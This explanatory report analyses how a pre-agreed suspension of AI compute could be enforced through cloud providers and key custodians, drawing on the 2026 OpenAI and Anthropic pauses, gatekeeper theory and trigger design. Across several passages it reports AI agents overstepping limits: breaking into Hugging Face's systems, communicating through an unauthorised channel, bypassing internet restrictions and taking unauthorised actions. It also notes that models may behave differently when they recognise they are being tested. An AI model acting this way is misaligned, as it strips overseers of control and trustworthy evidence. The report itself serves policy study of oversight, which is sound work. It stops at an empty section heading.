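# Enforcing a pre-agreed suspension of AI compute through cloud providers and custodians

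## What is being suspended, and who holds the compute

A pre-agreed suspension of AI compute is a temporary, reversible cut in access to computing power for specified AI work, agreed before the event that triggers it. The parties may be AI developers or the governments that oversee them. In practice, "compute" means accelerators, the specialised chips (such as GPUs and TPUs) that developers use to train and run models. Developers often rent these chips from other firms, and may also leave access keys or copies of a model with third parties. In those cases, a suspension works only if those firms and third parties carry it out.

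Suppose a developer is training a new model on accelerators rented from two cloud companies and on a smaller cluster of its own. A security firm holds the key to the encrypted copies of the model. The developer has agreed with all three firms that training will stop if the model proves able to break into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. Halfway through the run, a test suggests that the model can do this.

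Under the agreement, the suspension begins only after a certifier, perhaps an outside auditor or a government office, declares that the agreed condition, called the trigger, has been met. The certifier depends on the developer's own testing staff for the test results, so if the staff withhold them, the suspension never begins.

Suppose they hand them over and the certifier notifies both cloud companies. Someone at each company has to confirm that the notice is genuine and work out which of the customer's jobs it covers, which may be hard if the developer runs dozens of jobs under one account. An engineer, or software following a standing instruction, then ends the job. But a training job saves its progress at intervals, and anyone with the latest saved copy (a checkpoint) and enough accelerators could resume training from it. So the cloud companies also have to block the developer from restarting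 the job, and the security firm has to withhold the key to the checkpoint. If one cloud company complies and the other hesitates, the developer can still use part of the computing power. Neither cloud company controls the developer's own cluster, where only the developer or the firm with the key can stop the work.

Each cloud company in this case is a compute provider, a firm that owns or operates data centres and gives others access to accelerators. The security firm is a custodian, which holds keys, chip licences or model weights on agreed terms and releases or withholds them as instructed. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, which together make up what the model has learned. The cloud companies and the security firm are all intermediaries, meaning parties, other than the developer, that must act for the suspension to work.

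Training sets those numbers, and developers do it in stages. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage and gives the model its basic abilities, as UA.News explained in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. Inference is the use of a model, whether to answer a question or to work through a long task as an agent. A workload is any training or inference job run on accelerators. For example, OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra, its largest training run up to then, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

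### A run, a model or an account

Suspending a training run is the least visible kind of cut-off. No customer loses a service, and training can resume from the saved checkpoint, though the developer loses time and may keep paying for idle chips. Suspending a deployed model means stopping inference on it, which its users notice at once. If several providers run the same model for the public, all of them have to stop.

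Closing the whole account is much cruder, because it shuts off everything the developer keeps with that provider, including the work meant to remove the danger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, while the company held back its largest run, it kept smaller training runs and evaluations going to test its safeguards. It also moved safety and alignment workloads (alignment is the effort to make models behave as intended) to newly secured environments first. Its new monitoring alone used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the inference it monitored. A provider that had closed OpenAI's account would have halted all this work, including the collection of evidence OpenAI wanted before restarting.

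A suspension can also be too narrow. The incident that led to OpenAI's August pause happened in July, when agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Running an evaluation is inference, so an agreement that applied only to "training" would not have covered it. OpenAI's own first step was to pause inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access.

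### Shutdowns, bans and slower schedules

People use "kill switch" and "pause" for several different things. In an emergency shutdown, they decide to stop during the event, use whatever means are available, and may not have considered how work would restart. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND regards a local shutdown as technically trivial. "You literally unplug a cable," he told the journalist Peter Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026). A bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. The bill was still in committee in mid-September 2026.

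Vermeer doubts that companies have the incentive to use a shutdown switch, even where one is easy to build, since a shutdown would lose them money and ground to competitors. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that such controls depend on companies deciding in advance how they will respond. A pre-agreed suspension is one way to do that, because it fixes the condition for stopping, the work that has to stop and the condition for restarting before anyone knows who will bear the losses.

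A pre-agreed suspension differs from a permanent ban, which has no condition for restarting, and from a government order, which doesn't require the developer's prior agreement. The US directive on Anthropic's models is a government order, so it belongs under "When a government compels or forbids a cut-off".

A slowdown, which the industry now calls "pacing", lengthens the schedule but lets work continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued instead for slowing down enough to steer. He proposed, among other measures, a legal waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with exemptions for safety, alignment and security work.

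Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, took the opposite view on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement, because he thinks that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is far shorter. The disagreement is about how much time safety research needs, but a developer needs a way to enforce a suspension whether it expects to need six weeks or six years.

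One of Amodei's proposals comes close to a suspension with a trigger. The law would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds, set by a regulator, without matching improvements in safety and security. Both the condition and the consequence would be known beforehand. However, his version relies on a government agency and needs no contract with a provider.

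### The pauses of 2026

In its summer pause, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had also found evidence that Astra might cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI itself set the requirements for restarting and judged that it had met them. It told the US administration beforehand that it planned to delay Astra's release, but a White House official described that step as voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Neither of OpenAI's statements mentions a compute provider that took part in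 the pause, or an outsider who could have prolonged it or confirmed that the machines had stopped.

The August statement did include something like a trigger, though an internal one. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

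On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were then unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the August rule applied to this alert, that is five times the half hour it allows. The delay arose within a single company, which didn't have to convince a certifier or consult a provider's lawyers.

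OpenAI followed with a much broader pause, covering all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its "most capable models". This pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done further red-teaming (attacking its own system to look for weaknesses). OpenAI also said that it would not resume training the model in the incident. Exame noted in *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) that the company did not say how long the wider pause would last or which other models it covered. An outside inspector therefore could not have checked the pause, because the inspector would not have known what was supposed to be idle.

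Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once required the company to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outran the company's safety controls. Anthropic removed that clause in February 2026, Firstpost reported. It didn't need anyone else's consent and only had to publish a new version. Over the summer, it paused work in some training environments after its models had taken unauthorised actions. Anthropic told Axios that the purpose of the pauses was to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes that isolate models under test (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

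The larger step came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted better security around the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei acknowledged in his notes to the essay that smaller-scale research has continued.

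In this case there was no running job to end, so a provider asked to enforce such a delay would have had to recognise and refuse the start of a large pretraining run while allowing the same customer's smaller experiments.

The blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), argued that nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the delay was real, since no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The blogger did concede that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its S-1, the registration document it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, and that a false statement there carries legal risk. That risk is a reason to believe that Anthropic moved something, but it falls far short of verification. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They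 might be able to see whether a run has begun, and a compute audit ("Verifying that the suspended work has stopped") could in principle give them more information, but seeing a run begin would not enable them to stop it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to four layers of control, set out in an analysis by the National Law Review. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team is to determine whether those controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess them too. An independent board committee is to oversee the reports and make sure the company fixes what the auditors find.

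The Accord is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, penalties, supervising agency or government certification. It also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor and what the board committee must do on learning of a serious problem. An auditor under the Accord might one day serve as a certifier, but the auditor's findings do not currently trigger a stop. Some signatories do have some control over other developers' compute, since Google rents out accelerators as well as developing models, and Nvidia makes the chips. But the four commitments concern each company's controls over its own models, and none of them obliges a signatory to cut off a customer.

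Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing across the industry. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step but the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The companies' statements and the coverage of the 2026 pauses contain no mention of an agreement that binds a compute provider to carry out a developer's pause. Large cloud contracts are mostly confidential, so such a clause could exist without the public knowing. OpenAI and Anthropic have described only pauses that they started and could end themselves.

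## Why enforce through intermediaries, and how far their reach extends

A developer cannot end a pause alone if the machines belong to a firm that has agreed to keep them off. The case for enforcing a suspension through compute providers has four premises:

- Frontier AI work (building and running the most capable models) needs large amounts of compute.
- Firms other than the developer control access to that compute.
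- Those firms can identify the work that the agreement covers, and stop it.
- The developer cannot quickly replace what it loses.

All four conditions have to hold for the same developer at the same time. In late 2026 they hold best for a developer that rents nearly all its accelerators and is halfway through a large pretraining run. They hold only weakly for a finished model that fits on a few machines, and they fail for a company that trains in its own data centres.

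The need for compute is the easiest premise to defend, at least for training. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) would occupy about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators for 90 days, running at 34% of their theoretical speed. Compute is also easier to control than other ingredients of AI, such as algorithms and datasets, which cost almost nothing to copy. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that outsiders can detect the large, power-hungry sites that training requires, suppliers can refuse access to chips, and the number of operations roughly indicates what a model can do.

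### Gatekeepers in theory

The idea of stopping one party by way of another is much older than AI. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. He set four conditions for making such gatekeeping compulsory, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*:

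1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
2. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

Compute providers meet these conditions unevenly. Carrying on after reaching a trigger would be misconduct, though reaching it is not. A fine would come too late if the developer had already finished the model and thought it worth more than the fine.

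Providers also have little commercial reason to act. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX, which rents out large computing clusters, could reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the agreed capacity is available, according to Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire*. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists among the well-known flaws of gatekeeping that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch. Kraakman treats weak private incentives as a reason to impose a duty, but they are also a reason to doubt that a provider will carry it out promptly.

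Detection should be easier for a provider than for an accountant. The certifier declares that the trigger has been met, so the provider only has to check whether the covered work is running, and it already keeps usage records for billing. The condition about market alternatives is more doubtful, because it depends on how many other firms could sell the developer the same service.

Kraakman also separated three roles, which Zittrain summarises. Whistleblowers alert the authorities, bouncers refuse to deal with people who fail a simple test, and chaperones use a close, continuing relationship to monitor and influence a client. A suspension mostly needs a bouncer, whose test is whether the certifier has sent a valid notice. A cloud company acting as chaperone would have to judge whether a model is dangerous, and it may have no expertise in that.

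Political scientists describe the same arrangement with a three-party model of regulator, intermediary and target. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) argued in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* that scholars should put the intermediary at the centre of their analysis instead of considering only the regulator and its target. Banks are a familiar example of intermediaries, since anti-money-laundering rules require them to verify customers and act against illicit transfers. The model closely fits a suspension ordered under a law, where the government is the regulator, the compute provider is the intermediary and the developer is the target.

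A voluntary suspension fits less well, because the developer helps write the rule, is its target, and chooses and pays the intermediary. In a companion article, *Enriching the RIT framework*, Abbott and colleagues stress how much depends on who selects the intermediaries and how. A developer could move its work to whichever provider looked least likely to enforce the suspension. An agreement could prevent this by barring the developer from running covered work with any provider that hasn't signed.

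Tuch doubts that gatekeeper liability is easy to justify. It supplements direct liability for companies and individuals, so its defenders must show that the combination deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, which is very hard. But his argument is about deterrence, and a provider that switches off the machines stops the work whether or not the developer fears a penalty. The case for using providers is therefore strongest where the harm would come quickly or a court could not undo it.

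### What a compute provider can do

Heim and colleagues describe four capacities in which providers could support AI regulation, and assessed how feasible each was in 2024.

| Capacity | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securer | Protects data centres, networks and stored models against intruders | Adequate against opportunists if customers also invest in security; inadequate against persistent, well-resourced experts |
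| Record keeper | Keeps records of its customers and their use of compute | High; providers already do this |
| Verifier | Checks who the customer is, what type of work it runs and how much compute that takes | Likely for large pretraining and inference jobs; finer detail requires access to code or data |
| Enforcer | Limits or withdraws access | High for a whole account; impossible for a particular model without access to code or data |

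Heim and colleagues describe enforcement actions that range from mild to severe. A provider could slow a customer's access or limit certain workloads while it waits for an approval, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. It could refuse to supply compute for a run above a set size until the developer proves that it has notified the government, or pause a run that exceeds its approved compute. It could also shrink the customer's allocation, fine the customer or shut down the workload of concern. The harshest response is to deny all access and report the customer to the authorities. Heim and colleagues had government rules in mind, but they add that providers could write safety conditions into their own terms of service and enforce those.

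A provider that can stop only a whole account would halt the developer's safety work too. Heim and colleagues were considering customers who might not cooperate, but a developer that agrees to a suspension beforehand can make the provider's task easier by reserving particular clusters for the covered work and naming them in the agreement. The provider could then withdraw those machines without reading any code. The developer might still run covered work on other machines, so the provider would have to compare the declared use with its own records, a check that Heim and colleagues propose ("Verifying that the suspended work has stopped").

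### Who rents and who owns

A provider's power comes from renting out chips instead of selling them. Heim and Egan (2023) pointed out in a comment to the US Department of Commerce, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, that a cloud company can shut off access at any stage, whereas a chip seller cannot halt a chip's use after export. Controls built into chips could eventually change that (see "Custody of keys, licences and model weights").

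Ownership of AI compute is concentrated, so an agreement would need few signatories to cover most of it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. However, Google and Meta also develop frontier models, so the owners of part of that 71% would have to restrain themselves.

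OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. An agreement to fully suspend one of these models would therefore have to bind Microsoft as a seller of the model, as well as the firms that rent machines to OpenAI. Microsoft would bear the loss on its own sales, because OpenAI has received no share of that revenue since a renegotiation in April 2026.

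Anthropic uses several compute providers, including SpaceX and Google, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. The SpaceX contracts alone could be worth $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, because it develops the Grok models. It would lose a great deal of rental income by cutting Anthropic off, but it might gain ground in the market. It therefore has more reason than an ordinary supplier to welcome a wrongful suspension, meaning one imposed when the agreed condition has not been met.

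The initial terms of those contracts end in January and March 2027. After that, either side may end them on 90 days' written notice, as the Russian site iXBT reported in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска будет обслуживать Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic could therefore drop a provider that it expected to enforce a suspension, unless the suspension agreement restricted that right.

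Epoch AI presumes that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions rely mostly on their parent companies' compute, although Meta has signed some rental deals. Google also rents compute. Daily Pakistan reports that Google is paying SpaceX about $920 million a month from October 2026 for around 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, and that Google first described the deal as extra capacity for its Gemini Enterprise agent platform. If SpaceX cut Google off, Google's business customers might notice before its researchers did, because Google could keep training on its own chips.

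The remaining large American developer, xAI, is now part of SpaceX. It was the only frontier developer that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) listed separately among chip owners. That may change, since OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning compute, and Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's TPUs in 2026. A developer that keeps its own chips in another firm's building would still depend on that firm for power and cooling, but if it also owns the building, no compute provider can stop its work.

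### A company that is its own provider

When Google trains a model in its own data centre, there is no independent intermediary. The managers who would have to cut the power answer to the same board as the managers who want the run to continue. Heim and colleagues would still apply the rules to such companies, even when they describe their use as internal. But they expect "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where developer and provider are one firm or have close financial ties, citing OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. They suggest outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer term, rules to ensure that providers and their customers are sufficiently independent of each other.

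Scrutiny alone would not stop a run. For that, the company would have to give a custodian control of something the run needs, such as a key, or a government would need the power to order a stop.

An agreement that relied on providers alone would also be lopsided. Google could cut off Anthropic's access to Google's machines, but no outsider could do the same to Google's own training. Developers that rent would have good reason to reject such terms or start buying their own machines, which is a strong argument for bringing in custodians or governments from the start.

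### How soon a developer could find other machines

Small amounts of compute are easy to replace. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in November that prices were rising for large, interconnected clusters but falling for allocations of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, according to Daily Pakistan. This is weak evidence because Musk rents out large clusters and benefits if people believe they are scarce, but it fits the scale of the deals that developers are signing. For illustration, a developer would need twelve allocations of 5,000 to replace the 60,000 accelerators in Heim and colleagues' estimate, and would have to be able to train across these scattered clusters.

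Large clusters do sometimes become available to rent. SpaceX had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites and rented it to Anthropic instead (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). The two companies made and amended their contracts between May and October, and Anthropic expects the full capacity by December. If delivery is on time, even a very rich customer with a willing supplier will have waited about seven months for its full order, though it received part of it earlier. A two-week suspension would probably end before a new contract delivered much. Over a year, a suspended developer could replace most of the compute it had lost, unless its new suppliers had also signed the suspension agreement.

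A suspended developer could bid for plenty of other compute. Epoch AI noted in 2026 that the top developers were not using a large part of the world's supply, though they might take a much bigger share within a few years. Other customers presumably use most of that compute already, so a suspended developer would have to outbid them. If the top developers come to dominate the supply, a suspended developer will have more trouble finding replacement compute outside the firms that already serve them.

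A developer with several providers may be able to continue a training run without new machines. Suppose, for illustration, that a run has 30 days left on 100,000 accelerators, of which one provider supplies 60,000, a second supplies 30,000 and the developer owns 10,000. Assume also that the run loses no efficiency when it continues on fewer accelerators. If only the larger provider suspends service, the run finishes in 75 days. If both providers do, it takes 300 days. Neither case is a full suspension, but the second would give a certifier or a government far more time to respond.

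Each provider sees only the computing it supplies. Ansari notes that providers' records don't combine a customer's usage across companies, and that a customer refused by one can divide its work among others. Tuch describes a similar problem in finance, where several gatekeepers work on one transaction and leave gaps between them, and proposes that they pool what they know. For compute, Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let cloud companies find the heavy users they share without revealing the rest of their customer lists. A pre-agreed suspension allows a simpler approach, in which the developer lists all its providers when it signs and updates the list with every new contract, so that the certifier can notify them all at once. The cryptographic check would still help catch a provider missing from the list.

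### Beyond the providers' reach

A foreign provider that has not signed the agreement has no duty under it. Heim and Egan warned that if the United States acted alone, customers might move to less regulated jurisdictions. Heim and colleagues add that some countries may try to attract these customers, as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes. A provider that has signed may also face conflicts between the laws of its home country and those of the countries where it has data centres.

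One proposed remedy for developers moving to lenient jurisdictions is a club of countries that makes access to the most advanced chips conditional on common oversight. It would work only while the United States and its allies led in making those chips, and it could damage the American chip industry. For a single suspension, the supply of large clusters limits where developers can move in practice. A lenient jurisdiction without a large cluster is of little use to a developer in the middle of pretraining, though it might be enough for inference.

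Cloud providers can't switch off machines on a developer's own premises and have no record of them, so the developer would have to disclose them.

Training across distant sites would weaken the argument further. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large training runs needed chips in one place. SpaceX's difficulties support this. Constantin, citing Bloomberg, attributes them to delays in the connections and to mismatched chips. But SpaceX was joining sites with different hardware, and a company that planned matching sites from the start might do better. Reinforcement learning is probably easier to spread across sites than pretraining, since much of it consists of separate attempts at tasks, which machines can run without constant contact. Ansari counts distributed training among the main threats to governing AI through compute. If it becomes routine for the largest runs, twelve small clusters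 could do the work of one big one, and an agreement would have to bind many more firms.

Deployed models are even harder to reach. Serving millions of users takes many accelerators, but a single copy of a model runs on a tiny fraction of the number used to train it. Ansari's later paper, *Beyond Training* (2026), argues that cloud companies can also act as intermediaries for inference, since they host both kinds of work. However, a training run is one long job for a known customer, while inference arrives as a stream of small requests, many of them automated.

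Some models also run on consumer hardware, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A provider can remove such a model from its own machines, but it cannot recall downloaded copies. Extra inference can also make up for less training. Ansari suggests that a capability that normally takes 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model can make repeated attempts or reason for longer. A suspension limited to large training runs could therefore let a developer keep making its existing models more capable.

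Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor, check or restrict inference, fifteen of which rely on technology already in commercial use. But these are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium capabilities. A developer that is cooperative when it signs a suspension agreement may be much less so when the trigger is met and a competitor is still training.

### Nvidia's reported approval of customers

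Nvidia is further up the supply chain, and for a time it reportedly tried to influence who could rent its chips. In July 2026 it launched the AI Compute Partnership, which helps smaller cloud companies finance data centres. Nvidia promises to pay for part of a site's capacity whether or not it uses it (a take-or-pay commitment), and it receives a share of the revenue above a guaranteed minimum. By 26 July it had committed $36 billion, typically over six years.

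The Wall Street Journal then reported that Nvidia had told some of these partners to lease its GPUs only to customers it approved, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. Nvidia also reportedly preferred to divide capacity among several smaller AI companies. Some cloud companies objected that they should choose their own customers. The Journal reported that Nvidia had put some deals on hold, partly because of these objections and partly because of internal concern about antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia denied that it had paused the programme, saying it was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Nvidia's quoted statement does not address the customer approvals.

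If the report is right, Nvidia's approval of tenants could close some of the gaps between providers. A suspended developer looking for replacement machines would be refused by every cloud company in the programme, including those that had never signed a suspension agreement. But approving a tenant before the lease begins is a much weaker power than stopping a job that is already running, and nothing in the report suggests that Nvidia asked for the stronger power or had AI safety in mind. The programme also covers only part of the market, and developers that use Google's TPUs could avoid it. The partners' objections suggest that cloud companies would resist a supplier's veto over their customers, even one meant for safety, so using Nvidia in this way would probably require a law, or at least terms that cloud companies accepted when they bought the chips.

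## The conditions that start and end a suspension

A compute provider that has agreed to cut off a developer needs to know when to do it. The trigger could be a test result, an incident, a date, a stage of development, or a measured quantity such as the compute used in training. The times in this comparison are rough judgements and assume that the developer cooperates.

| Trigger | Who knows first | What the parties may dispute | Time to certify |
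| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training passes an agreed number of operations | Compute provider and developer | Which jobs count towards the total | Hours to days |
| A test finds a dangerous capability | Developer's testing staff or an outside evaluator | Whether the test measures the danger | Days to weeks |
| An incident occurs | Victim or developer's monitoring staff | Whether the model caused it, and how serious it was | Hours for the basic facts, weeks for the cause |
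| A date arrives or a stage ends | Everyone, for a date; the developer, for a stage | When the stage began or ended | At once for a date, days for a stage |

### Measured quantities

A certifier could check training compute quickly from the providers' billing records. The parties could still argue over the count if, for example, a developer left out failed runs or the inference that produced its training data. A bigger weakness is that the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

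Compute may therefore work better for choosing which models to test. Amodei proposed a similar approach in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. According to the summary *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), his proposal would require third-party testing for models above a compute threshold and let the government block unsafe releases.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure of the model itself. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a text of N tokens, its logarithm is

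L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N],

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the correct first token, and so on. A lower L means better prediction. At 0.91 the model gives the correct token a probability of about 40% (taking the geometric mean), and at 0.70 about 50%.

*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics, and expects more between 0.68 and 0.70. That range is an extrapolation, not his proposed limit (Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026). He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect (do Rosario, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, 2026).

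Using perplexity as a trigger would invite disputes. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, so that the logarithms in the formula add up to −900 for both. If one model divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, they score 0.90 and 0.69. Only the second score falls in the range that Pachocki expects to bring new capabilities. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, but a certifier would also need a test text that every developer accepts and none has trained on.

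Pachocki's essay acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

### Tests and incidents

A capability test measures the danger more directly. Amodei's June proposal would require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But a low score is hard to interpret, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested. A high score is harder to dispute, though a developer could still argue that the test was too artificial to count.

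If the evidence comes from the developer's own risk report, the certifier also has to trust that report. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger TheZvi doubts that anyone could specify a report that companies would find hard to game, and asks who would audit such reports and decide whether they were good enough.

An incident leaves more concrete evidence, but that evidence may come only after someone has been harmed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part in the break-in, according to Exame. A certifier that waited for this level of detail would lose time. The agreement could instead rely on a fact the victim can confirm, such as an agent entering the victim's systems without permission. The parties would also have to decide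 in advance whether an intrusion during a test counts, because the developer will probably describe it as a testing error.

### Amodei's waiting period

A trigger based on a stage of development doesn't require anyone to detect danger. Amodei proposed a waiting period that would begin when a new model finishes training, before it helps to build its successors. A qualified agency could extend the initial 60 to 90 days substantially, according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

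The dates are easy to check once everyone agrees when training ended. But a developer that keeps adjusting a model after its main training run could dispute when that was, or deny that the model is "significantly" more capable than earlier ones, which it must be for the rule to apply. A compute provider would also struggle to enforce the restriction, because it depends on what the work is for. The same model on the same accelerators might be helping to design its successor, which the rule forbids, or looking for security holes, which Anthropic's own 14-day version allows.

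The delay might also achieve less than its length suggests. Häggström assumed that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control, so 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total even if all progress stopped during each one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) allows for research to continue during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI development, it estimates that a 14-day wait for each new model would delay superintelligence by 37 days in total, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. These figures depend on a speculative model of AI development, but it is plausible that research would continue in this way, which would weaken any suspension that left the previous model available for the same research.

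### "Actions that harm humanity"

Elon Musk has described the closest thing to a real trigger in a compute contract. After SpaceX leased its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic in May 2026, he wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI engaged in "actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* that the press release did not contain this term and that it is unclear whether the contract does.

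The term resembles an incident trigger, but Musk does not define harm in his posts, name a certifier or explain how Anthropic could contest a decision, and no public criteria have come to light. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, the blogger Willison (2026) presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called this "a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic". Musk's opinion can change quickly. He called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal, then approved the lease after spending time with its senior staff. The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision".

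Musk also spoke of reclaiming the compute, which suggests that SpaceX would take it back for good instead of suspending access.

SpaceX may not need the term. It disclosed in a stock market filing on 20 May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either party could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). A week later Musk described a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. He said that SpaceX had asked for the short lease and might need the capacity back if compute became "super tight", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. The filing included the notice period but not the 180 days. Later reports of initial periods ending in January and March 2027 fit Musk's description better,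 although the companies had amended their contracts by then.

Under either account, SpaceX could eventually take the machines back for commercial reasons. But ending the lease requires ninety days' notice, which is far too slow for an emergency. The entire training run of 10^26 operations that Heim and colleagues described takes the same amount of time.

### Who declares the trigger met

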